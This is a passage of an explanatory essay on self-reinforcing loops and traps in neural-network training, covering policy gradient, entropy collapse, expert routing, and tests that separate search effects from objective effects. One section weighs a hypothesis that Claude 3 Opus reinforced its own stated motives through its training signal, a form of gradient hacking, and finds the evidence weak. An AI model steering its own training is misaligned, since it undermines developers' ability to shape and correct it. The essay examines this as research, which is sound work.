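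Improving the inner search works well for adversarial training. At ε = 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 50.48 per cent robustness from ten-step training and zero from one-step training without early stopping. It also works for the model of a single number, where training with 1,000 sampling steps instead of 100 would settle within 0.01 per cent of m = 1. But a somewhat better search may only postpone the failure. Two-step training also collapsed in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, at larger values of ε. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so the experiments can only test the effect of improving the inner search.

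For DARTS, the reply covers only part of the problem. An exact inner search would train every candidate fully, however small its share, so no candidate would fall behind because it received too little gradient. But the outer objective would still score the whole supernet, even though engineers keep only a few pieces of it. *Fair DARTS* points out that the advantage of skip connections in the supernet does not carry over equally to the final network. Inner training cannot remove this mismatch, because it comes from the objective.

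The reply also fails if people want the cheap search's output for its own sake. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019) proposes discarding the learned energy and keeping the short sampler as an image generator. For that purpose m = 1.58 is correct, because 100 steps then give samples with the right average. Whether the trained model counts as trapped or successful therefore depends on whether someone intends to use its energy or its sampler.

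Another difficulty is that the inner problem may have many exact solutions. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) compares cold starts, in which the inner search restarts each time, with warm starts, in which it continues from its previous result. The two can lead to different solutions, and warm-started inner solutions can contain a surprising amount of information about the outer objective. *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023) summarises the consequences of warm starts as overfitting and information leakage.

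Suppose the inner search adjusts two numbers, a and b. Its loss is (a − 1)² under the first outer setting and (b − 1)² under the second. With a cold start from zero each time, the search finds a = 1, b = 0 under the first setting and a = 0, b = 1 under the second. With a warm start, the second search begins from the first answer and ends at a = 1, b = 1, because nothing in the second loss changes a. Both answers minimise the second loss exactly, but the warm-started one keeps a = 1 from the first problem. If a larger a improves the outer objective, the second setting will score better than it should.

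DARTS carries its weights from one step to the next, so an early lead for one candidate could have a lasting effect on the weights even if every inner search ran to convergence.

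## What happens when the model influences its own training signal?

An early lead matters even more when it also determines what a model learns from next. When a network trains on fixed data, its behavior doesn't change the examples it sees. In reinforcement learning, a policy (the rule that gives each possible action a probability) chooses actions, and training adjusts the probabilities according to the rewards those actions earn. Training gets no reward information about actions the policy doesn't choose, so the policy can keep avoiding a good action because it has rarely tried it.

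### Two unlucky draws

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, a better one that always earns 1 and a worse one that always earns 0.8. It chooses the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the log-odds of that choice. The policy starts at θ = 0, where p is 50 per cent.

The simplest method, plain policy gradient, makes the chosen action more likely in proportion to its reward. With a learning rate of 4, choosing the better action raises θ by 4(1 − p), and choosing the worse one lowers it by 3.2p. If the policy picks the worse action first, θ falls to −1.6 and p to 16.8 per cent. If it does so again, θ falls to −2.14 and p to about 10.5 per cent. About 42 per cent of runs start with these two draws.

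Yet the expected update always favours the better action. When the policy is equally likely to choose either action, choosing the better one raises θ by 2 and choosing the worse one lowers it by 1.6, so θ rises by 0.2 on average. In general the average rise is 0.8p(1 − p), which is never negative. With exact gradients, every run would move steadily towards the better action. Sampled gradients can move the policy the other way because both rewards are positive, so each draw strengthens whichever action the policy chose.

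Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, describe this as a vicious cycle in which a bad update produces a worse policy, which collects worse data for the next update. This fits the definition of a self-reinforcing loop used here, but whether it ends in a trap depends on how quickly the policy commits to particular actions.

### Does the policy ever try again?

Under plain policy gradient, the loop weakens as p shrinks, because when p is small, another choice of the worse action lowers θ by only 3.2p. If the policy keeps choosing the worse action, p shrinks roughly as 1/(3.2t), where t is the number of steps. These chances add up without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does, so the policy is certain to try the better action eventually. With the rising barrier calculated at the start, the chances of escape added up to only about 0.67.

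Half of the runs that begin with two bad draws try the better action within the next 20 steps, but a tenth still haven't after about 3,900 steps, and one in a hundred still haven't after about 6 million. A single early try helps a lot. At p = 10.5 per cent, it raises p to about 81 per cent.

Natural policy gradient settles on one action much faster. It rescales each update according to how much the update changes the probabilities, which in this example means dividing by p(1 − p). With exact gradients this is an improvement, because θ rises by 0.8 at every step, however small p is. With sampled actions, each choice of the worse action lowers θ by 3.2/(1 − p), which is at least 3.2. If the first sample is the worse action, p falls to 0.17 per cent, and a second such sample lowers it to 0.007 per cent. After the first such sample, the total chance of ever sampling the better action is only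 about 0.17 per cent, so about half of all runs never sample it.

A learning rate of 4 is extreme for this method, but a smaller one doesn't remove the problem. Chung and colleagues proved that in a similar two-action problem, natural policy gradient with any fixed step size has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever. In their simulations, 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs ended at the worse action as the step size increased.

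Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general condition in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. A method has a "committal rate" of α if, when the policy draws the same action at every step, the chance of choosing any other action after t steps shrinks as 1/t^α. The method is guaranteed to reach the best action only if α is at most 1 whenever the repeated action is a worse one. Plain policy gradient has a rate of 1, while natural policy gradient has an infinite rate. A low rate is not enough, since a method that never updates the policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

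Mei and colleagues also studied methods that can tell good actions from bad ones only by sampling them. They proved that, under certain conditions, such a method can either be certain of reaching the best action or have a chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. They suggest this is why popular methods based on natural policy gradient give such different results with different random seeds. They propose running several copies and keeping the best. In the two-action example, ten independent runs would all get stuck only about once in a thousand attempts.

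*Small steps no more* (2025) later strengthened the guarantee for plain policy gradient. It proves that the method reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, even with noisy rewards, if no two actions have the same average reward. The proof covers problems in which each decision stands alone, not the long sequences of actions common in reinforcement learning. In the paper's simulations, with four actions and a million steps, all ten runs converged quickly at learning rates of 1 and 10, but one in ten was still far from the best action at a rate of 100, and three in ten at 1,000. So a policy that is certain to reach the best action eventually may still appear stuck throughout a practical training run.

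### Subtracting the average

Most implementations subtract a baseline from each reward, so an action becomes more likely only if it does better than the baseline. In the two-action example, the average reward under the current policy always lies between 0.8 and 1. If this average is the baseline, choosing the worse action makes that action less likely, and the same two draws that cut p from 50 to 10.5 per cent would raise it to about 61 per cent.

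Researchers usually justify baselines as a way to reduce the variance of the gradient. Chung and colleagues compared a higher and a lower baseline that give exactly the same variance, on a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Some runs of natural policy gradient settled on the action worth 0.7 with the lower baseline, while all fifteen reached the best action with the higher one. Even the baseline with the least variance could lead to the wrong action, because it can fall below 0.7, and choosing the second-best action then makes that action more likely. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly finds that subtracting the policy's average reward lets natural policy gradient find the best action because it makes the updates less aggressive, even though their variance remains unbounded.

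Another remedy is to choose actions with a separate rule instead of the policy being trained. If that rule gives each action a sufficient chance, no action can disappear from the data. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient then converges to the best action, as long as the updates correct for the different sampling rule. This supports their explanation, because the remedy works by removing the step of the loop in which the policy determines its own data.

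The two actions compete for probability, but this is not selection in Wentworth's sense. Under natural policy gradient, an early lead mostly determines which action wins. Under plain policy gradient, the action with the higher reward eventually wins, as intended.

### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model is also a policy, whose actions are tokens, the words or pieces of words it produces one at a time. Developers often train such models on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and reward the model if the answer is right. During this training, the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens, often falls towards zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. A model with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time, so it has few alternatives to learn from.

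Entropy falls when training makes likely tokens even more likely. This happens when those tokens also tend to have high advantages, meaning that they appear in answers that score better than average. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares several ways to counter this. Clip-Cov blocks updates from a small set of tokens that most strongly combine high probability with high advantage. KL-Cov penalises large changes to the probabilities of such tokens. A third method adjusts an entropy bonus to keep entropy above a chosen floor, such as the model's entropy before training.

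The training rule can also change entropy. Many methods limit how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. If a probability can rise by at most 20 per cent of its current value, a token at 1 per cent can reach only 1.2 per cent, while one at 80 per cent can reach 96 per cent. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper limit raised entropy in training on mathematics, while removing the lower limit reduced it. It concludes that suitable limits can prevent entropy collapse without an entropy bonus. But entropy also falls when correct rewards suppress wrong lines of reasoning, as the training is meant to do.

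Low entropy is therefore a poor sign of a trap. In the two-action example, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.34 whether p drops to 10.5 per cent or rises to 89.5 per cent. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity in language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the models still solved 61 and 71 per cent of problems in the standard MATH500 test. Methods that kept more entropy did not consistently do better.

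The ranking also depended on how many attempts each model got. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, one trained with a method called DAPO had the highest single-answer accuracy on MATH500, at 77.2 per cent. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 92.6 per cent of the problems, but the model trained with KL-Cov solved 94.0 per cent. A narrower policy may give better first answers while losing some of the alternatives that further training could use.

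Keeping entropy up can work, but it doesn't guarantee success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes a run in which Clip-Cov kept entropy between about 0.64 and 0.73 after other methods had failed, and accuracy on simple questions improved. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, however, the MATH500 score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and never recovered. The model's answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent.

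*Not All Entropy Is Equal* suggests that this failure reinforced itself. Many methods compare a group of answers to the same question and learn only from differences in their rewards. Suppose each group has eight answers and every question is equally hard. At a success rate of 60.8 per cent, about 98 per cent of groups contain both right and wrong answers. At 0.2 per cent, only about 1.6 per cent do, and the model learns nothing from the rest. This is a good explanation of why the run stayed at a low success rate, but not of why it got there. The missing signal keeps the model from recovering, but a self-reinforcing loop would also need something that pushes it further away. The run was clearly trapped for the length of the experiment, though it may not have been in such a loop.

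Ordinary entropy collapse better fits the description of a loop, because the more the model favours an answer, the less often the alternatives appear in its training data. It is also a trap if some of the answers the model stopped producing were better than the ones it still gives.

### Experts that get all the practice

Something similar can happen on fixed data if part of the network determines which other parts are trained. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Only the chosen experts process the token, so only they receive a gradient from it.

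Suppose a router divides examples between two experts, and each expert's error halves with every 1,000 examples it processes. If the router sends 60 per cent of the first 10,000 examples to expert A, A's error halves six times and B's four times, which leaves B with four times A's error. If the router then sends 90 per cent of the next 10,000 to A, B's error ends up about a thousand times A's. B may have been just as capable of learning the task, but it received too few examples. Noam Shazeer and colleagues described this loop in 2017 and found that their router tended to keep choosing the same few experts.

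Engineers now routinely counter uneven use of a model's experts, sometimes by adding a penalty to the loss. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, relied mainly on adjusting the scores used to choose experts. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers chooses eight of 256 experts for a token, and training adds an adjustable number to each expert's score for that choice. For most of training, this number fell by 0.001 per step for overloaded experts and rose by 0.001 for underused ones. An overloaded expert's unfair lead of 0.1 over an underused one would disappear in about 50 steps.

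Routing collapse is closer to a loop with selection than the two-action policy is. The experts compete for examples, and a leading expert slows the others' learning by taking their training data, much as a leading candidate can in DARTS. An expert that learns faster can also overtake one with a small early lead, so the outcome may not be pure luck. But the winning expert attracts tokens by being useful, and the competition is part of the design.

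### Did Claude 3 Opus reinforce its own motives?

A more speculative case is Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model often adds unprompted statements about its motives, such as that it acts out of love for humanity and not ego. Fiora Starlight's February 2026 essay *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* describes a hypothesis by the pseudonymous writer Janus that these statements shaped the model during training.

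According to the hypothesis, a model's statement of good motives acts as a prompt for the rest of its response, making it more consistent with those motives. If the whole response earns a reward, training strengthens the statement along with whatever in the network produced it. Later responses are then more likely to contain similar statements, which training can strengthen again. An appendix to the essay argues that such updates mainly strengthen the parts of the network that were active, because units like ReLU neurons pass on almost no gradient when they are off.

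Starlight supports the idea with experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. For example, models trained to give 19th-century names for birds also began to use other expressions from that century. These experiments make it plausible that rewarding one sincere-sounding sentence affects more than that sentence, but they don't show that the effect reinforces itself. Unlike gradient hacking in the usual sense, the hypothesis doesn't require the model to plan its own training. Janus thinks that in realistic training the model influenced its training signal "mostly… intuitively rather than strategically".

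A commenter raised what seems to me the most serious objection, that the rewarded responses may not contain more of these statements than the unrewarded ones. If the model nearly always states its motives, it will do so in both, and training will weaken the habit as well as strengthen it.

Suppose the two-action policy chooses between a response with a statement of motives and a response without one, and both earn a reward of 1. The expected update is then zero. With the average reward as a baseline, every update is zero too. Without a baseline, each draw still makes the chosen action more likely, so the habit can take over by luck, but from fifty-fifty it is just as likely to die out. For training to favour the statements, they have to coincide with higher rewards, either because the scoring system rewards them directly or because they improve the rest of the response. Starlight accepts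 that the scoring system probably did reward them directly to some extent, so the rewards may explain most of the habit.

Other commenters proposed simpler explanations, such as a larger model or better training data. One worried that rewarding a response that protests and then complies would strengthen both behaviours, producing a model that agonises before doing the wrong thing. Another suggested that training may settle on a model that treats ethics either as something it loves or as a tiresome duty, and then rarely sample the other attitude. This suggestion is closest to the two-action policy, because an early difference could decide the outcome.

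### A habit without the loop

An experiment from the same month suggests another origin for the habit. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* notes that Anthropic introduced character training, which teaches a model a set of personality traits, with the Claude 3 models. The experiment applied a public version of this training to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model first answered questions with a list of 15 traits, such as a deep love of humanity, and then without the list. Training on about 350 examples then taught it to prefer the answers it gave with the list.

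In a test scenario, 100 per cent of the trained model's private reasoning texts contained unprompted explanations of its motives, as rated by another language model. The rate was nearly as high for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much lower for other models.

This is fairly strong evidence that the habit doesn't need a feedback loop. The pairs of answers stayed fixed during training, so the model's new statements could not affect what it learned from next. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also counts against the hypothesis. That model states its motives almost as often, but Starlight presents it as much less deeply committed to good behaviour. Starlight replied that only statements that read as honest should have the deeper effect. That could be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because someone has to decide which statements sound sincere.

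The experiment used only one model and one list of traits, and the trained model was somewhat incoherent. It also leaves open whether the habit affects the model's values. Character training might produce the statements, which then deepen those values, or it might produce the statements and deepen the values separately.

No published training logs confirm that Claude 3 Opus reinforced its own motives. If it did, each rewarded statement would have made the next more likely, forming a self-reinforcing loop. Calling it a trap would also require evidence that training missed a policy with a higher reward. A loop with selection would require several styles to have competed, and nothing in the evidence suggests that they did.

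## How can an effect of the search be told from an effect of the objective?

Claude 3 Opus may state its motives because training rewarded such statements, or because each statement made the next more likely. The finished model looks the same in both cases, and a similar doubt applies to almost any odd feature of a trained network. Settling it requires training again with something changed. Changing how training searches for a low loss should affect a feature that comes from the search, but not one that comes from the objective.

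An experimenter can replace the optimiser, make the search more exact, hold a suspected parameter fixed, or restart training from a saved checkpoint, but the results of all four experiments are easy to misread.

### Same loss, different optimiser

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in sequence. Each version shuffled the pixels differently. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo using identical starting weights and ten random seeds. Unlike AdamW, Shampoo takes some account of how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions, and their hidden layers used fewer dimensions to represent the images. In a related experiment, networks trained with Adam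 forgot much more than those trained with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

Changing the optimiser can change the network that training produces, but this is not evidence of a trap, because it also changes the implicit bias. In the earlier example where a and b must add up to 2, plain gradient descent arrived at a = b = 1. From the same start, an optimiser that moves a four times as fast as b arrives at a = 1.6, b = 0.4. The solutions differ, but neither optimiser met a barrier or missed a lower loss. For there to be a trap, the two optimisers must stop at different training losses.

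No single optimiser is always best, either. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) replaced Adam with Muon, a newer optimiser. Three different networks classified three-dimensional shapes better with Muon, but on two molecular datasets the average over seeds was about the same for one and worse for the other. These results are easier to explain by how well each optimiser suits the task than by a general tendency of Adam to get trapped.

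Some features need both a particular search and a particular objective, so they can't be credited to either alone. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), small transformers learned to move around a cycle in jumps of different lengths. With a squared-error loss, SGD learned a representation that the different jumps shared, while Muon and Adam apparently did not. With cross-entropy, neither SGD nor Muon seemed to learn one.

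### Networks found by guessing

The most extreme way to change the optimiser is to replace it with random guessing. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew random weights until a network classified all its training images correctly. Barriers cannot affect this search, because each guess is independent of the last. If guessed networks have a feature as often as trained ones, the path of training is not needed to explain it.

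The feature was generalisation, meaning accuracy on new images. The network was LeNet, a small image classifier with over 10,000 parameters, which had to separate two classes using between 2 and 32 training images. Guessed networks did about as well as those trained with SGD. However, the comparison included only networks with similar training loss, after adjusting for the size of their weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in a talk that SGD would do "much much better" without this matching.

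Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem in that Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights. These produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss and its gradients are tiny and SGD practically stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from these weights averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images, against 82.8 per cent for guessing. From standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Wider networks improved the accuracy of SGD but not of guessing, and extra depth improved neither.

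Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) extended the comparison to ten classes and up to 600 images in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 parameters, mostly restricted to the values 1 and −1. Guessing weights would have taken far too long, so they used a random walk that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. From its path they estimated how many weight settings produce each combination, and hence how well a typical network that fits the training data perfectly generalises. The table gives their results for the smallest network on MNIST, as the percentage of new images classified correctly.

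| Training images | Typical random fit | Exact gradients | Minibatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. This is true when the advantage is measured in percentage points, but less clear when it is measured as a ratio of errors. With 30 images, the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as the network trained with exact gradients, and with 600 images it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

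Other work attributes less of networks' generalisation to the search. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025) used a related method on networks with up to a million parameters, and its 2026 journal version reports that typical low-loss networks usually generalise better than those found by SGD. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that guessing can generalise too. If a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, then a larger network of width W and depth D, chosen at random from those that fit all n training examples, errs on at most about wdWD/n of new inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is because very many settings of the large network compute nearly the same function as the small one.

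All these studies compare networks that already fit their training data. They measure implicit bias, which is the search's tendency to reach some good fits rather than others. A network can generalise badly without being trapped in the sense used here.

### Does another seed give another result?

Changing the random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data, but not the optimiser. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, five times under each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied.

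*PolyPythias* (2025) added nine new seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent, apart from a few outlying runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. These became similar early in training, then diverged, and slowly became similar again only in larger models.

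The agreement between seeds makes it unlikely that ordinary language models reach very different losses by chance. But every run may still fall into an equally bad trap. One-step adversarial training, for example, collapses in run after run when the changes to the images are large enough, so its seeds agree too.

### Making the search more exact

If an imperfection causes an effect, reducing the imperfection should weaken the effect. One can test this with larger batches, shorter steps, more precise arithmetic or a longer inner search. Exact gradients freed all of Zhao and colleagues' two-unit networks, and multi-step attacks prevented the collapse in adversarial training at common settings. Each improvement points to a specific imperfection. A fair test of shorter steps also needs more steps, because halving the step size halves the distance training can cover in a fixed number of steps.

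A more exact search can also get stuck more easily. Minibatch noise may keep one run near a local maximum of the loss, but it can help another escape a poor local minimum. If making the search more exact doesn't change the result, the objective is not necessarily the cause, because even gradient flow follows only the local slope and can miss a lower minimum beyond a barrier.

In the experiments by Pakman and colleagues, exact gradients gave higher average accuracy on new images than minibatches in 16 of 18 comparisons, though the spread between runs was often large. This suggests that sampling noise affected the results, but it doesn't suggest that the noise trapped training.

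### Holding one parameter fixed

One can test for a loop by freezing the parameter suspected of raising the barrier and checking whether more runs escape. In DaemonicSigil's landscape, this means keeping the hills at a constant height. In a real network, freezing the parameter also stops it from learning anything else, so the loss may change for reasons unrelated to barriers. A useful control is to freeze another parameter that matters about as much to the loss. Where a rescaling leaves the network's output unchanged, as with a and b in the two-weight model, one can hold the imbalance fixed and let the product ab change freely.

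The timing of the intervention also matters. Andriushchenko and Flammarion set an enlarged filter to zero after a collapse, which showed that the filter was distorting the slopes. Testing whether its growth caused the collapse would require limiting the filter's size from the start. Even then, another filter might grow instead, so a collapse would not rule out a loop.

The experiment also has to run long enough. When the valley's barrier starts at a height of 5 and rises by 0.01 per unit of time, 65 per cent of runs are still in the valley after 100 units, compared with 51 per cent when the barrier stays at 5. Detecting this difference reliably would take nearly 200 runs of each kind. After 1,000 units, the figures are 51 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and about 15 runs of each kind would be enough.

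### Stuck or slow?

A slow run can look like a trapped one until someone trains it for longer. In the guessing experiments, the SGD runs hardly moved once they had fitted every training image because their gradients were tiny, not because a ridge in the loss separated them from a better solution.

Another example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to a liquid that cools too fast and sets as glass, which then rearranges itself very slowly. The paper describes the networks as trapped in solutions that do not generalise. But networks that grok leave those solutions if training continues long enough, so by the definition used here they are trapped only if the run ends first.

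A comparison between two optimisers can mostly reflect how well each was tuned. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), the validation loss of a language model trained with Muon ranged from 2.96 to 3.46 across thirteen learning rates. The worst result came from the lowest rate, 0.0001, where the run may simply have needed more steps. The range is about sixty times the standard deviation across seeds in the 300-million-parameter models, although those used different data.

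No finite run can prove that the search will never escape a region, but extending the runs tenfold, rather than by a tenth, can show how the chance of escape changes over time. With a fixed barrier, the same fraction of the remaining runs should escape in each equal period. If that fraction falls, the barrier may be rising, or the remaining runs may have had higher barriers from the start.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

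To help separate these explanations, one can save the weights at several points in a single run, start many branches from each copy with different noise, and count how many escape. If the barrier in the example rises, 49 per cent of branches from the start eventually escape, compared with 22 per cent from a copy saved after 100 units and 9 per cent from one saved after 200. If the barrier is fixed, the same percentage escapes from every copy. Differences between runs cannot explain a decline, because all the copies come from one run.

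Branches can also differ in their conditions, such as batch size or optimiser. If training remains stuck in the unchanged branches but reaches a lower loss in the changed ones, better weights were reachable from that point and the original search was missing them. Experimenters should save the averages that momentum and Adam keep, and resume the learning rate schedule where it left off. Otherwise, the restart itself may be what lets training reach a lower loss.

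Peleg and Hein used a similar design, starting SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images. SGD almost always improved these networks' accuracy on new images, and the results did not differ significantly from those of ordinary training. The guessed networks were therefore not stuck, at least for SGD. The experiment does not show whether SGD's own solutions are traps. Testing that would require restarting from those solutions with a different method.

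### What would show selection?

A test for selection has to show that, over repeated competitions, the ability to hold the search predicts which pattern wins.

One would first start many runs in each pattern and record how long they stay there. New runs would then be free to move between patterns. In the earlier two-valley example, 72 per cent of runs finished in the valley where runs tend to stay longer. About 40 runs would usually be enough to distinguish this result from an even split.

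A pattern could also win because it has a lower loss or because more runs reach it first. The comparison should therefore use patterns with similar losses, start the same number of runs from each, and record every move between them. A more direct test would be to strengthen a randomly chosen pattern, as with DaemonicSigil's splotches. Architecture search and mixture-of-experts models are convenient places to try this because engineers have already labelled the competitors, whereas in most networks someone would first have to find them.

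### What is possible at scale?

Guessing works only on tiny problems. The estimate by Pakman and colleagues for one network with 152,000 parameters and 600 training images took 645 hours on a workstation with four or six graphics processors.

Training runs can be repeated for larger models, but rarely enough times. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used single runs for its main experiments because compute was limited, and added two seeds for its most important setting, a model with 3 billion parameters. The baseline's average benchmark scores across the three runs were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. If 30 per cent of runs fall into a trap, the chance that none of them does is about a third with three runs and about 3 per cent with ten. Selection is even harder to test, so for now tests of it are limited to small models.

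Freezing a parameter takes little more compute than an ordinary run, but in a large model it is hard to know which one to freeze. Computing exact gradients over a huge dataset is impractical, but using a batch ten times larger for a short period may be feasible.

Restarts suit large models best because developers already save checkpoints, and ten branches, each one per cent as long as the full run, add only about a tenth to the compute. If a branch with slightly changed conditions quickly reaches a much lower loss than an unchanged branch, the original search was missing a better solution. If it does not, the branches may have been too short.
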